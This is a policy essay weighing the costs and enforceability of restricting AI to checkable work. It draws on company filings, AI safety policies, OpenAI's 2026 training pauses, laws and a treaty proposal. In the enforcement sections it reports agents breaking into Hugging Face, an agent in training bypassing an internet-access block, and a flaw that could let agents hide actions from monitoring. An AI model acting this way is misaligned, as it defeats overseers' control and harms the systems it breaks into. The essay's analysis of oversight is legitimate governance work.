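The technical reason is that acting helps an AI learn. A doctor who chooses each test after seeing the last result usually reaches a diagnosis sooner than one who must order every test in advance. Similarly, an AI that chooses its own data and experiments can learn more from the same effort. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent can decline to act and so work as a tool, and it does better where acting helps. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn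 when to stop acting.

The proof covers performance but not harm. An agent that could do everything a tool does could also do damage, such as breaking into Hugging Face. But buyers see performance first, and developers have moved toward agents, as Gwern expected. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

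Gwern argues against a ban on action, but the checkable-work rule doesn't require one. An agent in a sealed computer can run hundreds of experiments and hand over one result for checking, so it keeps much of the technical advantage. The economic argument applies wherever a person does the checking. It is weaker where a program does, because a program like Lean can check work without breaks, and the checker in the water tank example could approve each action before the pump moved. The rule therefore puts its adopters at a disadvantage mainly in work that only people can judge.

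### Two cases for a small loss

Aguirre thinks people "may lose surprisingly little" by doing without the most dangerous systems. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that people have barely begun to use the AI they already have, and that some of the most capable systems are narrow ones that predict scientific results or recognise speech. He says medicine already has researchers, so giving them powerful tools would be enough. He accepts that cures would take longer and considers this a real drawback.

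But his estimate is for his own looser rule, which would allow a lot of unchecked advice. Someone could accept that estimate and still expect large losses from the checkable-work rule. He also gives no figure for the loss.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations adapt slowly and AI is often too unreliable for important work. Factories took about 40 years to get much from electricity, since owners first had to redesign their buildings around it. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it, partly because it relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

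If they are right, the unrestricted firm would give AI much less work than was assumed in the model. Suppose it uses AI for the permitted 60% and only a quarter of the remaining 40%. Without checking costs for either firm, it pays $6 + $1 + $30 = $37, while the restricted firm pays $46. The unrestricted firm then gets only 24% more output per dollar than the restricted firm, compared with more than four times as much in the original model.

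Narayanan and Kapoor don't support checking everything by hand, however. They argue that if a person must approve every action, either the person ends up approving actions without really checking them or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. They agree with Gwern about this competitive disadvantage, although they expect safer firms to do well in general. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. Their example of safer firms doing well is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads, Cruise lost its licence and then closed, and Uber sold its unit. They think safety helped cause these results. But regulators can see a crash and react to it, while bad strategic advice may go unnoticed for years.

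### What customers are paying for

Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public, filed in October 2026, provides some evidence on these arguments. The company's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), and $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

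Much of that growth came from software. Claude Code, an agent that writes and tests programs, was earning over $200 million a year by July 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025). By December it had passed $1 billion, according to vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code*. These figures are annualised, meaning a recent month's sales multiplied by 12. A billion dollars a year is about $83 million a month, or 22% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in 2025. Claude Code's share of December revenue was probably lower, since the company's total sales were rising. But many customers also write code with Claude through other products, such as Cursor, so Claude Code's sales understate how much of the company's business is coding.

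Firms also seem to spend less on AI per person for employees who don't write code than for developers. They pay under $75 a month on average for each employee who uses Claude's business version and doesn't write code, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). The software company that He and colleagues studied was spending about $856 a month per developer, more than 11 times as much. That company had unlimited AI budgets, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

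Catalini and colleagues explain this pattern by arguing that the first AI products to spread widely were for chat, pictures and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. If they are right, a restricted developer would keep many of today's best customers. It would lose some of their coding work, because plenty of software has poor tests.

The pattern may not last. In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that reads files and operates other programs. Rijo reports that, according to the prospectus, Cowork has been adopted faster than Claude Code was at the same point after its release. Some office work is easy to check, such as moving figures between spreadsheets, but much of it involves judgement. A developer that adopted the restriction would have to turn down a growing share of it.

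### How fast people are handing work over

Anthropic also uses Claude heavily in its own work. At the prices it charges customers, the value of its staff's use of Claude rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, roughly doubling every month, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Since April, that value has exceeded the company's monthly spending on staff, not counting pay in shares. In September, Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code, and the daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

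The volume of code is a poor measure of what Anthropic gained. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, and that nobody outside the company has verified several of its internal figures. Anthropic also sells the product that these figures advertise. Even if an engineer wrote code 45 times faster, and writing it had taken half of their time, they would get slightly less than twice as much work done.

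Anthropic credits Claude with part of a larger gain. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024, while its staff grew a little more than fivefold. But customers were also buying much better models, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from Anthropic's own use of Claude.

Other firms have gained much less. AI raised a developer's output by about 50% at the company He and colleagues studied, and Demirer and colleagues found 30% more releases across GitHub. A firm can't lose more from a restriction than it would have gained from AI, so these modest gains limit what most users could lose for now. They support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the present, but the monthly doubling inside Anthropic is a reason not to assume that the limit will stay low.

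Developers have more to lose than their customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that, of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026, at most 27% went to serving customers and at least 66% to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The prospectus describes a loop in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The restriction would allow Claude's tested code into that loop but not its judgement about which research to pursue.

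### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a careful developer is *L* months ahead of its nearest rival and works at a fraction *f* of the rival's speed. The rival closes the gap by 1 − *f* months each month, so the lead lasts *L* ÷ (1 − *f*) months.

| Careful developer's speed, compared with the rival's | How long a four-month lead lasts | Lead needed to stay ahead for two years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 months | 2.4 months |
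| 80% | 20 months | 4.8 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 12 months |
| 0% (a full pause) | 4 months | 24 months |

A four-month lead is realistic. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models trail the best commercial ones by about that much, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. According to the same article, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed in front for long, so the lead over the closest commercial rival is probably shorter.

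A mild restriction could therefore be practical even for a developer with a small lead, while a severe one would use up the lead almost as fast as stopping. In the invented example, a research project that took 28 days under the rule would take AI 10 days without it. The careful developer would move at 36% of its rival's speed, and a four-month lead would last about six months. In reality the difference in speed might be smaller, because both developers would have to wait for the same experiments to run on their chips. It might also grow over time if the rival's better models sped up its research further.

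A developer's research funding depends on keeping up with competitors. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A developer whose models fell half a year behind might still, like Waymo, find buyers who valued its caution, but it would have to compete with cheaper models of the same quality. Anthropic warns investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors that don't adopt them.

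### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic has already tried to bind itself and then loosened the commitment. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it said it would add stricter safeguards if a model reached certain levels of ability. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

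The pledge was never quite unconditional. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by one of the people who pushed for the change, earlier versions allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for making the pledge seem firmer than it was.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies finished after more powerful models had come out. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, such as protecting a model from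 the most capable foreign intelligence services.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the main justification for dropping Anthropic's promise to pause was a collective action problem. If a responsible developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports the policy's conclusion that this could make the world "less safe".

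This is a serious argument, but every developer can make it, and if all of them do, nobody slows down. It also concerns a full pause, the bottom row of the table. A developer that kept its coding and mathematics customers would lose ground more slowly. Anthropic's record supports the case for a milder restriction. The company says that its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse came at a reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first. Rivals may therefore copy a restriction that is not too burdensome.

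A second justification GovAI reports is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, since crossing one would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Similarly, a developer that is allowed to use only checkable work has a reason to call a doubtful check good enough.

The position hasn't changed much since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company will let in outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only together with the industry. Still, Anthropic's founders could choose a costly restriction more easily than the managers of an ordinary listed company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits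 against a stated public purpose, and its founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026).

### A firm, a country, everyone

The restriction can ruin a firm while costing the world much less. Suppose a product used to cost $100 to make. An unrestricted firm can now make it for $10, and a restricted firm for $58, as in the version of the model where the AI costs a tenth and checking a fifth. If competition pushes the price down towards $10, the restricted firm loses its business. Its customers lose nothing, because they can buy from the other firm, and if both firms are in the same country, most of the profit stays there.

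If a whole country follows the rule, its firms no longer undercut one another, but foreign firms still undercut them. The country can allow imports at $10, which shoppers will like but which will close domestic factories, or it can block imports and pay $58 for goods made at home. A government has a better reason than a firm to accept some loss, since it also has to deal with accidents whose costs firms pass on to other people.

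Military strength is different, because a country can't buy it from its rival. Gwern argues that the US armed forces are sliding towards fully autonomous drones despite promising to keep people in charge, partly because they struggle to recruit enough pilots to oversee the drones. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. Aguirre thinks racing would only decide which country a superintelligence takes over first, and he wants governments to spend the money on provably secure software and tamper-resistant chips instead. Much of that work can be checked, and it would defend a country against cyberattacks, but it wouldn't make up for slower decisions on a battlefield.

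If everyone complied, no one would lose customers or wars to a less careful rival. Everyone would pay $58 for the product, much less than $100, but would give up a further saving of $48. They could get the rest of the benefit by lifting the restriction later. Aguirre relies on this when he argues that we would lose less by waiting than by rushing, because almost everyone would still enjoy the benefits.

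People who die while the restriction delays AI's benefits would never receive them. Cancer, for example, kills about ten million people a year. If unrestricted AI would find a treatment that prevents a tenth of those deaths, and the restriction delays it by five years, about five million more people would die. If the restriction also reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people alive, it saves more lives in expectation than are lost to the delay, as long as the reduction is more than about 0.06 percentage points.

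Someone who thinks the danger is real will find that threshold very low. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the kind of superintelligence that most such catastrophes depend on, and might estimate that the reduction is below even that threshold. The delay might also be much shorter, since a restricted AI could still propose drugs for trials.

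## Could anyone enforce it?

To enforce the rule, someone needs a test of what counts as checkable, and the people bound by the rule will have reasons to stretch that test. They could, for example, relabel a task. Suppose a company may not ask an AI which of two rivals to buy, so it asks for a spreadsheet that values them both. An accountant can confirm every sum, but the results depend on the growth rates assumed. At a discount rate of 8%, a rival that earns 10 million a year is worth 200 million if its profits grow by 3% a year forever, and 333 million if they grow by 5%. If the AI chose the growth rates, the company has still received the AI's advice on which rival to buy.

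Users can also get around the restriction by splitting a task. A campaign manager could ask for a list of districts by their margin at the last election, a travel schedule without clashes, and twenty leaflets whose figures match official statistics. Each item passes its check, but nobody has checked the campaign plan they add up to.

People can also use a checked answer for an unchecked purpose. A program may correctly calculate the average wait at each clinic in a city. If an official then closes the clinic with the shortest wait, the tests on the program don't support that decision, because patients may have stopped going there for reasons other than low need. People may also trust a model more broadly because one of its answers was checked. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann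 hypothesis, a famous open problem, made with help from a research version of Claude. Volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematics library said they had verified it. Exame points out that this check covers one piece of mathematics, not the model's safety in other uses.

An enforcer could deal with all of these by applying the rule to decisions. Anyone who acted on an AI's work would have to record the decision, the check that supports it and who ran the check. The company could then show a check on its sums but none on its growth rates. However, an inspector would have to judge whether each check covers the decision, and companies would dispute those judgments.

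A list of permitted tasks, each with a named check, would leave less to argue about. An entry might be "a repair to a program, accepted if the recorded attack fails and all existing tests still pass". Aguirre argues that governments should define anything they prohibit as crisply as possible, and that grey areas need strong institutions to manage them. The list would keep AI out of some safe work until somebody added it, but an outsider would have the best chance of enforcing this version of the rule.

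### What a developer can enforce

A developer that runs a model on its own computers sees every request and can refuse customers, uses and tools, but it doesn't see what customers do with the answers.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the closest precedent. In August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

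OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers where the models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it then assessed these workloads one by one before letting them resume. A developer could apply the checkable-work rule similarly, by approving each kind of work separately. The monitoring OpenAI added uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

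On 20 September, an agent in training got around OpenAI's block on internet access. The company stopped that run and then announced a pause on "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system again to look for others.

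OpenAI resumed training frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It disclosed this on 23 October and says it won't resume training the model involved. During the pause, its test agents found weaknesses in almost every internal service that still had some outside connection. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI will now train its most capable models without internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate.

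A developer can therefore stop a whole class of uses within days if it wants to. But this limit applied to tools, whether or not the work could be checked. It would have stopped an agent using Lean to prove a theorem, while a model without tools could apparently still have given advice on strategy. Stopping a single run was also slower than it should have been. The September run didn't shut down automatically as expected, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

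OpenAI wrote the terms, judged whether it had met them and decided when to resume. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, quotes online commenters who asked in August what evidence outsiders could see. Some suspected that a company could use a "safety pause" to explain away a training run that had gone badly. Outside reviewers have since had some access, and in October METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

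Anthropic is trying a limit based on purpose, which is closer to the checkable-work rule. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, for 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. All three evasions would work here too. For example, a faster program for running experiments helps capabilities research and alignment research equally, and the team that wants the program also decides which kind of research to label it as.

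### What a government can enforce

A government can require licences, send in auditors and fine companies, none of which a developer can do to its rivals. Existing laws include some of these powers, but they don't restrict AI to checkable work.

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, test the models against attack, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These duties depend mainly on how much computing power went into a model and how large the developer is, so a company could meet all of them and still sell unchecked advice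 on any subject.

The AI Act contains one rule that resembles the restriction. When an AI system identifies someone at a distance, for example from a camera image, the organisation using it may not act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act allows exceptions for police and border authorities, and the EU has postponed such duties to December 2027. Legislators could write this rule because the decision is narrow and the check is obvious. A similar rule for business strategy would be much harder to write.

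California could also enforce the checkable-work rule against a large developer that voluntarily wrote it into its published framework. Under the state's law, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is tiny for a company like Anthropic, which took in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate in 2026.

The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker still. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it, and the Associated Press described it as a way for the companies to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It has no legal force and doesn't limit what anyone may use AI for.

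The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would go further by requiring developers to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to the office of Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill. Being able to switch off a model would make any restriction easier to enforce, but someone would still have to notice that a user had violated the restriction.

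Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that only a law can secure wide compliance. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes the principles he proposed for federal law in November 2026. Companies would have to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of a dangerous one. Independent assessors would work inside each company with the same access as its employees.

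Of these measures, the embedded assessors would help most in enforcing a limit on uses. Some of the most important work AI does, above all research on the next AI, never reaches a customer. Exame reports that people at OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed keeping future frontier models inside their laboratories. If they did, an inspector who looked only at products would not see those models. An embedded assessor could ask which research decisions had relied on a model's judgement and what check had supported them.

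Courts could enforce part of the rule too. Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable at once, meaning their developers would pay for harm even if they were not negligent. Developers of systems that lack one of those properties would get a "safe harbour" and usually pay only if they were at fault. A legislature could create a similar safe harbour for anyone who can show that the work passed an adequate check. Users would then have a reason to keep records, and no inspector would have to read millions of requests. But courts act after the damage, so liability would do little to prevent a catastrophe that left nobody alive to sue.

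### What governments could enforce together

A company can avoid one country's rules by moving, and its foreign rivals are not bound by them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would halt progress towards AI far more capable than people, possibly for decades, but let people keep using today's AI.

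The main limit is on the total number of calculations used to train a model:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Only with approval, and under monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, an open model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, four times the threshold for prohibition. Scher and colleagues chose cautious numbers because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model.

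To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. An H100 performs up to about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision calculations a second, and training might achieve half that. At that speed, 16 H100s would reach the monitored level in about a week and the prohibited level in two years. In the monitored buildings, inspectors would have continuing access to the chips and would check whether the chips were being used to train new models or run existing ones.

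The treaty would also ban some research, because better methods let developers get the same ability from fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls threefold every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would take less than 10²² after a little over four years, so nobody would have to approve or monitor its training. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and confirm that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Narrow systems such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

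A country that broke the treaty would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions at first, and then other measures to disrupt its project. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would slow beneficial uses, give up America's lead and create powers that governments could abuse, such as tracking researchers, but they argue that a race would concentrate power even more. They also accept that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist yet, and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency.

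### Watching uses and watching training

A training run is much easier to detect than a particular use of the trained model. A run of 10²⁴ calculations would keep 1,000 H100s busy for about 12 days, and somebody has to buy, house, power and cool them. A model can write a strategy memo in about a minute on part of one server, and from outside, the server looks the same as it does when the model is writing a proof.

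An inspector could sample requests. Suppose a company handles 100 million a day and an inspector reads 30,000 of them, chosen at random. If one request in 10,000 breaks the rule, the chance of missing every violation is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. But if a general asks once for advice on starting a war, the inspector has a 0.03% chance of seeing that request. Sampling can catch frequent violations, but the most dangerous violation might happen only once. Sampling would also expose customers' secrets to the inspector.

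Special chip features wouldn't solve this, because they could limit how much AI people run, and where, but can't reveal what anyone does with the answers. Aguirre describes chips that stop working unless someone keeps renewing a licence, and chips whose location a station can confirm from how quickly they answer a signal. Scher and colleagues say that controls on running models would have to be more invasive than controls on training them. They want training to stop before it produces a model that is dangerous to run, because after that both training and running would need controls.

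A cap on training is therefore easier to enforce than the checkable-work rule, but it can't replace the rule. It stops people from building more capable models but doesn't limit how far they rely on the models they have. Under the treaty, a minister could still ask an existing model whether to go to war.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the hardest case because they trail the best commercial models by only about four months, according to a May 2026 estimate by Epoch AI. If the leading developers restricted their AI to checkable work today, anyone could probably download an unrestricted model of the same ability by early next year, provided the gap stayed the same.

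Once people have copies of a model, its developer can't see their requests or withdraw their access. A kill switch doesn't help, since the computer's owner controls the switch. The treaty's chip limit doesn't help much with existing models either. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, the equivalent of 1,000 H100s working for about two months. But it runs on a single H100, and the treaty would let people own 16 without monitoring.

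Governments could require a licence to release the weights of a very capable model, or require developers to leave the most dangerous subjects out of its training data, although retraining can restore some of that knowledge for little money. But a licensing rule in one country doesn't bind developers in another, and several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies.

Regulators could also enforce the rule where people use the results. An aviation authority can demand the same evidence for flight-control software whether a person, a commercial AI or a downloaded model wrote it. This works for medicines, bridges and bank software because these already need approval before use. It fails for private decisions and does nothing to stop criminals.

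### If only some developers adopt it

The restriction can reduce the total risk even if only some developers adopt it, because each developer adds to that risk. Suppose five leading developers each have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. If three of them adopt the restriction and each cuts its own risk to 1%, the total falls to about 11%, even if the other two change nothing.

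Companies that adopt the rule early would develop the lists of permitted tasks, the records and the monitoring that a law would need, and find out which parts don't work. Scher and colleagues note that arms control agreements have usually grown in stages. If several companies committed to the rule, it would also help governments, because the other companies would find it harder to claim that the rule is impossible to follow.

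The case against the rule is that careful developers may lose their lead to the others. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. OpenAI said that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it wants common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out. These are all full pauses, which use up a lead faster than the checkable-work rule would.

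In the example with five developers, the two sides disagree about how the two unrestricted developers would respond. If those two gain customers and money from the others and take more risks as a result, their yearly risk might rise from 4% to 8% each. The total would then be about 18% again, and the restriction would have achieved almost nothing. Nobody knows how strongly rivals would react, but a government that could hold those two to even a loose limit would preserve most of the reduction in risk.
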